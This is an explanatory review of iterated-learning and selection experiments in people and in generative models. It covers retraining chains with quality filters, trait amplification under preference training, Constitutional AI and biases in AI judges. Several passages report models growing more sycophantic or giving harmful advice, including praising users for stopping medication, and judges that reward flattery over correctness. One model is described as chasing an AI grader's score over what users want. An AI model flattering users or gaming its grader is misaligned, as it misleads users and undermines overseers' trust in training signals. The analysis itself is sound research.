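Scores were lower where the best arrowhead was further from the prior, although the difference between the last two environments was not statistically significant. In all four environments, participants who could test their designs scored higher than the arrowheads from the no-feedback chains would have. Feedback therefore moved the chains away from the prior, but the prior still influenced them.

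Thompson and Griffiths simulated learners who had no memory bias, tried four random designs near the one they inherited and passed on the best. These chains moved to the best arrowhead in every environment, so the limited number of tests does not explain why the human chains fell short. More generations would probably not have helped the human chains either, because they had stopped improving after the third.

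### Where the compromise comes from

Let θ_t be the width in generation t, θ* the best width and μ the average width under the prior. In each generation, as in the researchers' 2019 model, memory moves the width a fraction λ of the way towards μ, where:

λ = σ² / (σ² + δ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the error in perceiving the arrowhead, and δ² is the variance of the prior. A poorer view or a stronger prior makes λ larger.

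Testing moves the width uphill by α times the slope of the score. For a quadratic score, f(θ) = c − (k/2)(θ − θ*)², the slope is k(θ* − θ). The average change in one generation is therefore:

λ(μ − θ_t) + αk(θ* − θ_t)

The average stops moving when the two terms cancel, which happens at:

θ = μ + β(θ* − μ), where β = αk / (αk + λ)

Thompson and Griffiths reach the same formula, except that they subtract the slope, as is usual when minimising an error, instead of adding it. Their arrowhead score peaks at the best design, so subtracting its slope would lead away from that design. The formula makes sense only if the step goes uphill and k is positive.

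The researchers estimated β at 0.33 for width and 0.34 for length, so moving the best width by 40 pixels changed the average arrowhead width by about 13 pixels. In the model, the prior therefore had about twice as much influence as the score.

The experiment tests whether the fitted line agrees with the prior from the separate no-feedback chains. In the model, the prior average has a coefficient of 1, and the regressions gave 0.98 for width and 1.00 for length. The experiment does not test whether the compromise is linear, because each dimension had only two best values and a straight line can pass through any two averages. Thompson and Griffiths also report that the regressions explain 97% of the variance, but this is weaker evidence because the figure seems to measure variation around zero instead of around the average arrowhead.

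The compromise accounts for only part of the lost score. An arrowhead exactly at the predicted average would earn about 940 calories in the least intuitive environment and 993 in the most intuitive one. Participants averaged 856 and 950, mostly because individual arrowheads varied widely around the average.

In this experiment, selection came from each participant's own trial and error, and no judge removed poor arrowheads before they reached the next person. An outside filter could have produced the same average. If the prior and the fitness curve are both bell-shaped, and the fitness curve has twice the prior's variance, the mean of their product also lies a third of the way from the prior's mean to the best design.

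More accurate copying would distinguish the two explanations. If participants looked at the arrowhead for longer and λ fell to a quarter of its value, trial and error would raise the weight on the best design from a third to two-thirds. With a filter that acts on one design per generation, the weight would stay close to a third, and the chain would only take longer to reach it. Every participant saw the arrowhead for three seconds, so the experiment supports a compromise between prior and score but doesn't show how a filtered chain would reach one.

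### Choosing whom to learn from

The arrowhead chains gave each participant a single predecessor. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) let people choose their teachers, which brings the experiment closer to the models of competing variants. Its 3,450 participants had to work out the hidden order of six images by comparing two at a time, and earned more if they needed fewer comparisons.

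The experiment had 20 populations and 12 generations. Members of the first generation worked alone. Later participants could each learn from up to three members of the previous generation. In ten populations, participants chose whom to learn from after seeing how well each candidate had performed. The other ten populations had the same first generations, but their participants chose without this information.

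Two strategies became common, selection sort and gnome sort. Selection sort makes the same 15 comparisons every time, so it is easy to describe and remember. Gnome sort compares neighbouring images, and the result of each comparison determines which pair to compare next. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but people found it harder to pass on. Only 20 of the 150 people in the first generation used it.

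In the last four generations, gnome sort dominated eight of the ten populations in which people could see performance scores, and selection sort dominated nine of the ten in which they could not. Average performance in those generations was 0.51 with visible scores and 0.43 without them, out of a theoretical maximum of 1. People working alone averaged 0.33.

Only about 35% of people who learned from a high performer became high performers themselves. If nobody rediscovered a good strategy, high performers would therefore disappear unless they attracted nearly three times their proportional share of learners. Learners could see scores, which seems to have given high performers enough of an advantage to persist.

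The populations without visible scores do not cleanly measure the prior, because their members still practised the task and earned money for doing it well. Selection sort may therefore have spread in them partly because it worked. The comparison does isolate the effect of choosing teachers by their results.

Practice could also explain improvement over generations. In a follow-up, people worked alone for 52 trials, as many as four generations had in total. They did worse than the populations with visible scores but better than those without. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, caution that such comparisons are not straightforward. A lone learner becomes more efficient with practice and remembers failed attempts that a chain would not pass on, but may also lose motivation.

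### Good scores without improvement

Choosing successful teachers does not always lead to better solutions. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units. All three colours worked equally well, and a second nutrient on the same plant added nothing, so the best plan was to give each plant one blue nutrient. Participants did not know these rules and had to learn from their scores.

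In half the chains, all the plants were grey. In the other half they had colours, which encouraged people to match the nutrients to the plants by colour, for instance by giving a purple plant red and blue nutrients. Each chain had four generations of three people. From the second generation on, participants saw the final scores and written advice of their three predecessors and chose one to learn from.

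The expected score rose by about 17 points per generation with grey plants and by about 3 with coloured plants, though the smaller rise was not significantly different from zero. The results differed even though selection on scores was similar in both settings. Participants chose the highest-scoring predecessor 72% of the time with grey plants and 78% with coloured ones.

Saral and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variation. With coloured plants, 52% of the plans that participants tried were unique, compared with 78% with grey plants. The most common colour-matching plan made up 16% of all plans passed on. Likewise, in the theory of retraining on chosen outputs, outputs improve on average only while some are better than others. A strong prior can therefore weaken selection by limiting the options the selector sees.

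The scores were also noisy. Under the experiment's rules, matching every colour would cost 98 units and the best plan would cost 18, but the harvest varied so much that the best plan would outscore full colour matching only about 70% of the time. This noise made good plans harder to recognise, but it was the same in both settings, so it does not explain the difference between them.

In an earlier version of the experiment, participants chose a predecessor without seeing the scores, and neither kind of chain improved significantly. Selection therefore seems to have been necessary for the improvement with grey plants. It may also have had some effect with coloured plants that four generations were too few to reveal, since the 95% confidence interval for the change with those plants runs from a loss of 7 points per generation to a gain of 12.

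### A better solution from outside

If people rarely try a good solution themselves, someone else could show it to them. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, tested this by putting an algorithm into chains of people. Players had 15 seconds to choose a route of eight moves through a network of six nodes. Each move changed their score by a known amount, from −100 to +140 points.

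People tend to stop considering a route once it involves a large loss, even if bigger gains follow. The researchers built 800 networks, and this habit lowered the expected score in half of them and raised it in the other half. They ran two chains of eight players on each network, or 1,600 chains in total, with 177 people who each played up to 80 rounds. In one chain of each pair, an algorithm with the opposite habit played second. Every player saw the previous player's route and score, but nobody knew when that player was an algorithm.

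In the networks where the human habit lowered scores, the person immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected without the algorithm. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which was not statistically significant. From the fifth generation onwards, no advantage remained.

People copied more moves from higher-scoring routes. But at equal scores, they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from other people. They also copied less from human routes that contained more large losses. Since they did not know who had produced a route, they were probably reacting to the losses in it.

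Selection in these chains was weak because a player could copy or ignore the previous route but could not look for a better one elsewhere. Human-only chains still improved by about four points per generation in the networks where the habit lowered scores, so good routes accumulated to some extent. The algorithm's contribution faded because the algorithm acted only once, while the human habit acted in every later generation.

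The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of a single good example than about the effect of a permanent judge. Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated chains in which algorithms appeared at random positions, and these chains kept some of the improvement. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports a later experiment in which human populations did preserve machine discoveries.

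### Passing on beliefs as well as behaviour

A chain can also fail to improve because its members pass on too little of what they know. Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, studied learners who received both data from the world and information from a predecessor. Participants had to learn how one quantity depended on another. Groups did no better than single learners who had only data from the world when predecessors passed on only examples of their behaviour, but when predecessors could communicate how plausible they found different hypotheses, knowledge accumulated and the groups eventually learned the correct relationship.

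Learners who see only behaviour each start again from the original prior, but those who receive a predecessor's full probabilities can use them as a new prior. Evidence then builds up over the generations, as long as each observation is new. The difference resembles the one between a fixed and a moving reference model.

### Languages that people learn and use

In the experiments so far, a score set by the researchers determined which solutions were better. A language's users can do the selecting instead, because ambiguous words make it harder for them to communicate.

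Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran chains in which people learned an invented language and then tried to recall it for the next person, without having to communicate with it. According to Smith, languages that began with an unrelated label for every object lost labels and rapidly became unable to distinguish one object from another. A language with few labels is easy to learn, so learning on its own favours it.

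In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) added communication by having pairs of participants learn a language and then use it with each other. When a new pair took over in each generation, the languages became structured, with parts of a label standing for parts of its meaning. Pairs who continued throughout kept their unrelated labels.

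Communication alone did not produce structure, because unrelated labels also tell objects apart. New learners added a pressure toward structure because they found structured labels easier to learn. Simulations of rational learners in the same study support this explanation. Prior times fitness predicts this kind of result, because selection removes languages that work badly for communication and the prior determines the outcome among those that work about equally well. However, the experiment did not measure the prior or the fitness of each language, so it cannot confirm the formula.

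The 2008 study also included something close to an outside filter in its second experiment. When a participant gave several objects the same label, the researchers kept only one of those objects in the material for the next person. Ambiguous labels were therefore less likely to be passed on, and structured languages emerged even though nobody used them to communicate. The filter only removed ambiguity, and the learners turned the surviving labels into a system.

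A similar attempt failed with a different set of meanings. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes chains in which people named triangles that varied continuously, so there was no fixed set of shapes or colours to build labels from. With no pressure for distinct labels, the participants' languages divided the triangles into categories. An artificial pressure to make more distinctions did not produce structured labels, but structure appeared within the labels when people used the language to communicate.

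The effect of a rule against ambiguous labels can therefore depend on what learners find easy to do with the material. Neither study varied how strict its artificial pressure was or how many labels had to survive it. In the single-chain theory, prior times fitness predicts a larger shift when more outputs have to pass the filter. Testing that prediction would require chains that differ only in this number.

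## Tests with generative models

Experiments with generative models are easier to control than experiments with people, because researchers can use an identical learner in every generation and rerun a chain with only the filter changed. But many studies run only the filtered chain, whose output might have changed in the same way without the filter. Researchers need to compare several chains to separate the filter's effect from the learner's.

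| Condition | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| No filter | What the learner does to the output by itself |
| Random filter that keeps the same amount | Whether having less data explains the change |
| Real filter | What the judge's choices add |
| Different starting data | Whether the chain still depends on where it began |
| Judge from another model family | Whether the result depends on one judge's habits |
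| New random numbers for every request | Whether the sampling software caused the change |

The random filter helps separate two effects of a real filter, which favours some passages and also leaves the next learner with a smaller sample, from which rare phrases can disappear by chance. A random filter of the same size has only the second effect.

Researchers also need to measure quality and diversity, preferably with something other than the judge's score. A chain that repeats one excellent answer can have the same average score as a chain that produces many different good ones.

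### When the random numbers repeat

The last condition in the table comes from *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026). In their chains, a small language model continues 4,200 openings from Wikipedia paragraphs, a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on them. They ran this chain twice with StableLM-2-1.6B, and the runs differed only in whether the seed, the number that determines a program's random draws, changed between generations. The share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations when the seed stayed the same, but ended at about 95% when each generation had a new seed.

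A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software that runs it uses random numbers to pick one. If the user set a single seed for a batch, the software in this experiment used the same random numbers for every request. As a result, some words appeared at the same position in many unrelated passages. Training on those passages made these words more probable, so they were picked even more often when the same numbers were used again in the next generation.

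Giving each request its own seed prevented this collapse in all seven models that had shown it. In the collapsed StableLM chain, one phrase eventually appeared in every passage, although its core was absent from the prompts and from the first passages the model wrote with separate seeds. Someone who saw only that chain might have taken the phrase for part of the model's prior. Liu and Han found signs of the same problem in data that Kazdan and colleagues released from a similar experiment. In one round, three-quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each.

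Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models Liu and Han tested became incoherent within three generations. By then, 93% of the samples from one of them, Granite-3.3-2B, contained a long run of symbols. Nearly all the four-word sequences in the three models' output stayed unique, so the diversity score alone would not have revealed the problem.

### A chain with most of the controls

Guo and colleagues come closest to covering the full list. Besides the chains that kept the top 70% or a random 70% of passages, they ran one with no filter and one with different starting text. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

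The main measure is compositional structure, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical forms. For example, two sentences about someone giving something to someone else should follow the same pattern. The score is the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in form across pairs of sentences, and it averages 0.43 in human text.

Without a filter, the score of LLaMA-2-7B's text rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The table compares the starting text with the tenth generation under each filter. The second row gives the models' accuracy on COGS, a separate test of whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar parts. The third gives the share of verbs with regular forms, which rises when a model writes "wringed" instead of "wrung".

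| Measure | Start | No filter | Random 70% | Top 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional structure | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on COGS | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regular verb forms | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

The random filter made almost no difference, so the real filter's benefit came from the judge's choice of passages. The real filter also preserved more variety. After ten generations, the filtered text had a vocabulary of about 22,800 words, compared with 14,200 without a filter and 28,400 at the start. The diversity of its grammatical constructions was 4.28 bits, equivalent to about 19 equally common constructions. The unfiltered text had 3.14 bits, equivalent to about nine.

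To test whether the starting text mattered, Guo and colleagues began another unfiltered chain with artificial text that had completely regular grammar. The chain's score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 but ended at 0.33, close to the ordinary chain's 0.31. This suggests that the starting text has little lasting effect on unfiltered chains. The researchers also take the early rise as proof that the model was creating structure and not just removing noise. The evidence for this is weaker, because the final scores of the five ordinary runs ranged from 0.29 to 0.33, so a rise of 0.02 could be chance. Guo and colleagues did not run the filtered chain from the artificial text, so it is less clear whether the starting text has a lasting effect on filtered chains.

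The judge, LLaMA-2-13B, belongs to the same family as the learner and might have favoured text like its own. But when the researchers replaced it with Flan-T5-XL, from another family, the final score was 0.47, almost the same as before. They also repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B as the learner, whose score ended at 0.34 without a filter and 0.47 with one. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the judge and learner being related, although judges from different families can still share some preferences.

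The sampling settings filtered even the chain that had no added filter. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.8, which makes probable words more probable. If a model gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.8 changes them to 85% and 15%, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%. The software also excluded the least probable words at each step. At a temperature of 1, this chain kept more structure (0.37) and more varied constructions (3.52 bits), so some of the decline at 0.8 came from the sampling settings.

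These results fit convergence to the prior multiplied by fitness better than convergence on the top-scoring text. Compositional structure in the filtered chain peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation and slipped to 0.48 by the tenth, still well above the unfiltered chain. If the models had copied the selected text faithfully, whatever the judge favoured should have kept spreading. The theory predicts this compromise between the prior and the judge's preferences when every generation restarts from the base model.

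This match is only in direction, because a numerical test would require the rate at which each kind of passage passed the filter, which the researchers did not measure. The chain may also have been far from its end point. Guo and colleagues estimate how quickly the changes shrink from one generation to the next, and their estimate implies that the filtered chain would need about 33 generations to cover 95% of the distance to its end point. For the unfiltered chain, the same calculation gives 17 generations, but another appendix gives 25 to 30.

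Neither formula explains why structure rose and then fell when there was no filter. A chain of samplers with two hypotheses moves steadily towards its end point, but chains with more hypotheses can take a less direct route. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to a pressure to compress the text, which first produces useful rules and then removes distinctions that readers need.

LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B date from 2023 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Stronger models may copy text more faithfully, which would reduce the influence of their prior and make concentration more likely. The judge also combined scores from three tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which task preserved the structure.

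### When selection only slows the decline

*No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) compared a random filter with several real ones in chains that never restarted. In each of six generations, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 80 long documents from the same prompts, a filter kept 40, and the latest model continued training on those 40.

One filter kept the documents in which the model had been least certain of the next word. Another used a formula that needs no model and can be calculated from the text alone:

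H = n log₂ n / Σ_i Λ_i

Here n is the number of words in the document, and Λ_i is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word i that has not appeared earlier. In a repetitive document, a phrase has to be longer to be new, so the Λ values are large and H is low.

After six generations, H averaged 0.79 bits per word with the random filter, 1.16 with the uncertainty filter and 1.43 with the filter based on H. Documents from the H chain also had 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary than those from the random chain. The uncertainty filter did not significantly improve either measure. After one round of training, the model's uncertainty was about the same for all its documents, so ranking them by uncertainty was little better than choosing at random.

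Mitchell had GPT-4o-mini rate the documents' quality from 1 to 5 without telling it which filter each came from. The H chain scored 3.23 for following instructions and the random chain 3.00. For coherence, they scored 2.35 and 2.20, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The filter did not protect general ability, as accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 73% to about 65% in all three chains. Scores on two other tests did not differ between the chains.

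These results fit neither prior times fitness nor concentration on the top score. The H filter chose the highest-scoring half of the documents in every generation, and each model continued from the previous one, so the theory of faithful copying predicts a rising average score. Instead, the average fell from 3.98 bits for the documents chosen in the first round to 1.43 for the final model's documents. Training on 40 documents at a time evidently added more repetition than the filter removed. The closest parallel is the error threshold in the population models, where copying errors can overwhelm a variant that selection favours.

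The choice of score also mattered. Mitchell's filter that removed documents with many repeated four-word sequences did no better than the random filter. A filter that kept the documents a standard compression program could shrink least gave 17% more distinct three-word sequences than the random filter, a smaller benefit than H gave.

Mitchell ran one chain for each filter, so the statistical tests compare documents within chains and do not measure how much a chain's result would vary between runs. The three filters ranked in the same order in a second set of chains with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which makes a chance result less likely.

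A filter can improve the learner, rather than just slow its decline, if it adds information the learner lacks. Yi and colleagues retrained a handwritten-digit generator that improved with a verifier's help, but without the verifier its digits degraded severely and lost much of their variety. The verifier provided information about what real digits look like, whereas Mitchell's formula could only detect repetition.

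### Image generators that follow the reward

The clearest cases of concentration on the top score come from Ferbach and colleagues, who tested their theory on simple artificial data and on photographs. In one artificial experiment, the data formed eight clusters of points and the reward favoured points near the centre of one cluster. In another, the data formed two crescents and the reward was a classifier's probability that a point belonged to the first. Generators trained only on points chosen by reward ended up producing a single cluster or a single crescent. When half the training data was real, the generators remained stable and put only some extra weight on the favoured region.

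The experiments with photographs used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes such as planes and cars. A generator first learned from 50,000 real images. In each of ten rounds, it then produced 50,000 new images, and a simulated user picked 2,500 of them for retraining. A separate image classifier supplied the reward.

In the first test, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane. In a comparison, an image with probability 1 therefore had exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of an image with probability 0. The generator's output collapsed to planes, as the theory predicts.

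The second reward depended only on how confident the classifier was, whichever class it chose. The average reward again rose steadily, but some classes became much more common than others. The classifier was presumably more confident about some kinds of object, so rewarding confidence also favoured those objects. A judge can therefore change the mix of outputs in ways its designers did not intend, even if its criterion seems neutral.

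When two-thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the reward rose and then levelled off. This matches the compromise the theory predicts for chains with reference data.

The main experiments did not include a chain with random picks. Some of the imbalance in the second test could therefore have come from repeated retraining, which can favour some classes even without selection. Retraining alone is a much less likely explanation for the collapse to planes, because the researchers had chosen that class in advance and three independent runs gave similar results.

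Results are less clear when selection is less consistent. Wei and Zhang ran a similar loop on CIFAR-10 in which 20% of the curation was random. In one run, the average reward was still rising in the later rounds, which they interpreted as partial alignment with the users' preferences. They also tested attacks that corrupted the selection. One attack led to a lower average reward than another but a higher share of cars, the users' favourite class, so the share of a favoured class is not always a good substitute for measuring the reward.

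A judge can also influence models it never scores. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) describes two image generators that retrain side by side. In one setting, the first generator trains on its own curated images, and the second trains on curated images from the first. Both also train on real images. When the researchers raised the curated share of the first generator's data from 50% to 60%, the first generator's reward rose and the second's fell. Both began to produce warm-toned images sooner. The second generator was moving towards the preferences of the first one's users and away from those of its own users.

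### Quality that rises and then falls

In language models, a loss of variety can eventually reduce quality as well. In self-play training, a model learns from problems that the training loop generates. *R-Diverse* (2026) compares two such methods over five rounds with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. With the older method, R-Zero, the average score on mathematics tests reached 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The newer method penalises problems that resemble earlier ones, including those that look different but require the same skill. With it, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6.

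The comparison suggests that repetition caused much of the decline, since the penalties target repetition. It doesn't isolate the effect of a judge, because the loop also changed the problems from round to round. It does show that a short experiment can mislead, since one that stopped after three rounds would have shown R-Zero improving. If the test score is treated as fitness, the later fall also fits neither formula, because both predict that selecting for a score should raise it or hold it above the unfiltered level.

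### Traits that mostly fail to grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that training a model's successors on its output usually does not strengthen the model's tendencies, such as flattery. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

The researchers gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples. The traits included flattery, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical style they call "bliss", and a tendency to give harmful advice. Each trained model then answered open-ended questions about everyday problems, and its answers became the training data for the next model. In the basic version, every generation restarted from the initial model, and no judge selected the answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait and the coherence of the text from 1 to 100. The researchers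 counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth generation or later, its score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

Most traits faded or stayed about the same. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 generations. This fits the theory for unfiltered samplers, in which more data slows the drift back to the prior.

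The exceptions came mostly from very small data sets. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 initial examples, it faded almost to zero by the sixth generation. When Roe and colleagues reran the cases of amplification with new random seeds, amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs if they kept the same first model, but in only one of 170 if they also retrained it.

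The second figure probably exaggerates how fragile amplification is. For some traits, two extra training examples could decide whether the first model had the trait at all, so many of the retrained models had little of it to amplify. Chance alone also doesn't explain every case, since hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs with the same first model, often ending in repeated apologies. Some models may therefore easily converge to an end point of this kind.

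When free-standing documents replaced answers to questions, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. The harmful advice and bliss traits in Qwen3-32B grew with 30 documents per generation but not with 50.

Amplification often made the text less coherent. The optimistic models ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. But some models amplified for flattery still wrote fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication. Checking for a drop in coherence therefore won't reliably catch every harmful trait.

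### When preferences make traits grow

Traits grew much more reliably under *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. In each generation, Roe and colleagues continued training the latest model, using its answers as the chosen ones and the initial model's answers as the rejected ones. This imitates a developer whose users always prefer the newest version.

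Optimism and bliss rose over the generations, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and harmful advice barely rose. Coherence usually stayed fairly high, although sentences became much shorter. The number of plausible next words, a measure of variety, increased as the traits grew and fell only in the runs that became incoherent. The models were therefore finding more ways to express a trait instead of settling on one answer.

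When every generation restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large data set in each generation, and even there the growth ended after the second generation. Continuing from the latest model was not enough on its own to amplify the traits. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B continuously on its own documents, without preferences, they found no significant growth.

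A calculation helps explain why restarting worked. An answer is more likely to be the chosen one in a pair if the latest model gives it a higher probability than the initial model does. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore acts as its fitness. With unlimited data and complete training, the next model would be:

π_next ∝ π_start × (π_latest / π_initial)^(1/β)

Here π_start is the model that training starts from, which is also the reference for the penalty, and β is the penalty's strength. Suppose the latest model has twice the initial model's odds of showing a trait. At β = 0.4, the strongest penalty in the experiment, complete training would raise those odds to 11.3 times the initial level if it started from the latest model, and to 5.7 times if it restarted from the initial model. The trait should grow quickly in both cases.

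The experiment stopped well short of complete training. In most runs, each generation trained on between 40 and 160 pairs, once each, and so changed only slightly from its starting model. These changes add up if each generation continues from the last, but restarting undoes them. Longer training in each generation could make restarting less protective, which would fit the one exception.

The continuous chains come closest to concentrating on the top score, because the preferences kept rewarding whatever distinguished the latest model from the initial one. But no independent judge read the answers. The newest model's answer was always treated as the preferred one, however extreme it was, whereas real users might stop preferring a trait once it became too strong. The experiments also used small data sets and only 12 test questions per trait. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds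 of preference training build on one another, and watching for traits that users tend to reward, such as exaggerated positivity.

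## What an AI judge rewards in one round

When Roe and colleagues trained models on preferences, they always labeled the newest model's answer as preferred. In RLAIF, an AI judge can prefer either answer. The traits that spread therefore depend on what the judge rewards in practice, which can differ from the criteria in its instructions.

### From written principles to a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that human feedback had already made helpful and gave it requests meant to draw out harmful answers. The model answered, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Training on the rewritten answers produced the starting model for the next stage.

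That model then wrote two answers to each request. The researchers gave a judge the request, both answers and one of 16 principles picked at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the probability the judge assigned to each choice, so a 70% preference counted for less than a 95% one. They collected 182,831 such comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture. This model scores individual answers, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

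Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the request over equally harmless evasions. The assistant trained on human labels had learned to dodge sensitive questions, because its labels came from a period when crowdworkers rewarded evasion.

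Too much training on the AI judge's preferences could also make the new assistant overly harsh, or lead it to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

Developers can also skip the preference model and let the judge score each answer directly. A popular way to do this is to give the judge a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "contains no commas" (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). Developers use rubrics to compare models and to supply rewards in training.

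As of 2026, leading laboratories publish little about how they use AI feedback. Anthropic made one of the clearer statements in January, when it said that Claude models rank responses for training. Zeeb (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* that earlier OpenAI models supervised the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for an OpenAI release. Supervision could mean scoring answers or managing the training run.

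### The Price equation

To find out what a judge rewards, one can take a batch of outputs and record two numbers for each. The first, z, is 1 if the output has some trait and 0 if it does not. The second, w, is the probability that the judge approves the output, which is its fitness. If the next model reproduces the approved mix exactly, the average of z changes by:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average fitness, and the covariance measures how much w and z vary together. George Price published this equation, now called the Price equation, in 1970 as a general description of natural selection. It follows from subtracting the old average of z, E(z), from the average among the approved outputs, E(wz) / w̄. The difference is [E(wz) − w̄ E(z)] / w̄, whose numerator is the covariance.

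Suppose half the outputs flatter the user, and the judge approves 60% of those and 50% of the rest. Average fitness is 0.55, and the covariance between flattery and fitness is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.025. The change is 0.025 / 0.55, or about 4.5 percentage points, so the share of flattering outputs rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one round.

The equation also works for traits that come in degrees. Suppose answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the judge approves 55% of them, and every ten extra words raise the chance of approval by half a percentage point. The covariance is the slope times the variance, 0.0005 × 2,500 = 1.25, and the average answer grows by 1.25 / 0.55, or about 2.3 words.

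Price's full equation has a second term for changes that happen during copying. In a chain of models, this term includes the effect of the learner's prior. For instance, if training moved the model only halfway to the approved mix, flattery would reach 52.3%.

Reinforcement learning can select much more sharply than a single pass through a filter, so a small bias in the judge can become a larger one in the trained model. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each output by exp(reward/β) instead of w. If the reward is the approval rate and β is 0.1, the same ten-point gap gives flattering answers 2.7 times the weight of the others and raises their share from 50% to 73%.

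### Prediction and cause

The covariance includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany the trait. If flattering answers tend to be longer, and the judge rewards only length, flattery still spreads. Raw approval rates are enough to predict this, but stopping it requires knowing which feature the judge responds to.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a way to find out, using pairs of answers that deserve a tie. To test for a length bias, one answer is an expanded version of the other. To test for a style bias, one has markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other is plain prose. To test for a position bias, the two answers are identical. The bias score is:

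b = P(judge prefers the answer with the feature) − P(judge prefers the other one)

This score, b, can be used in the theory of selection to predict how a trait's share changes. If a model trains on the winners of randomly drawn pairs, with ties broken at random, a trait with share p gains p(1 − p)b in one round. For example, a trait with a bias score of 0.2 would rise from a 50% share to 55%.

### When approval lowers quality

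The same equation applies to quality. Selecting the answers a judge approves improves the average answer only if approval and real quality are positively correlated across the current model's outputs.

Wei and Zhang derived a condition of this kind for adversarial curators, but it holds for any imperfect judge. In their model, a fraction φ of the picks follow a second reward function r̃ and the rest follow r, the users' true reward. When there are many outputs to choose from, their update rule implies that one round changes the average of exp(r) by:

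(1 − φ) × Var(exp(r)) / E[exp(r)] + φ × Cov(exp(r), exp(r̃)) / E[exp(r̃)]

The first part is never negative. If a judge makes all the picks, φ is 1 and only the second part remains. This is the Price equation again, with exp(r̃) as the fitness and exp(r) as the trait.

The covariance can be negative even if the judge rewards quality. Suppose half the answers flatter the user, and 40% of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 60% of the others. The judge approves half of the wrong, unflattering answers, and flattery raises the approval rate by ten percentage points. If correctness raises it by only one point, accuracy falls from 50% to 49.5% in one round, because the judge favors flattering answers and they are more often wrong. Accuracy improves only if correctness raises the approval rate by more than two points.

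With five points for correctness, accuracy rises to 51.3% and flattery to 53.9%. Improved quality is therefore no evidence that the judge left other traits unchanged.

The sign of the covariance also depends on which model wrote the outputs. A judge that helps a weak model, whose answers are often plainly wrong, could harm a stronger one, whose answers differ mainly in style. The blogger thezvi has a similar suspicion about GPT-6.2 Astra, based on personal impressions rather than measurement. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

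### Length, style, agreement and position

Researchers have catalogued many features that sway AI judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists longer answers, majority opinions and emotional tone among them. It cites a 2024 benchmark that tested six biases, in which about 40% of comparisons showed signs of bias. It also cites evidence that rich formatting and fake references sway both human and AI judges, so replacing an AI judge with people would not remove every bias.

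Length is among the most persistent biases in AI judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests models that judge answers about images as well as text, and finds that length sways them even more than the order of the answers does. Some strongly favour the wordier answer.

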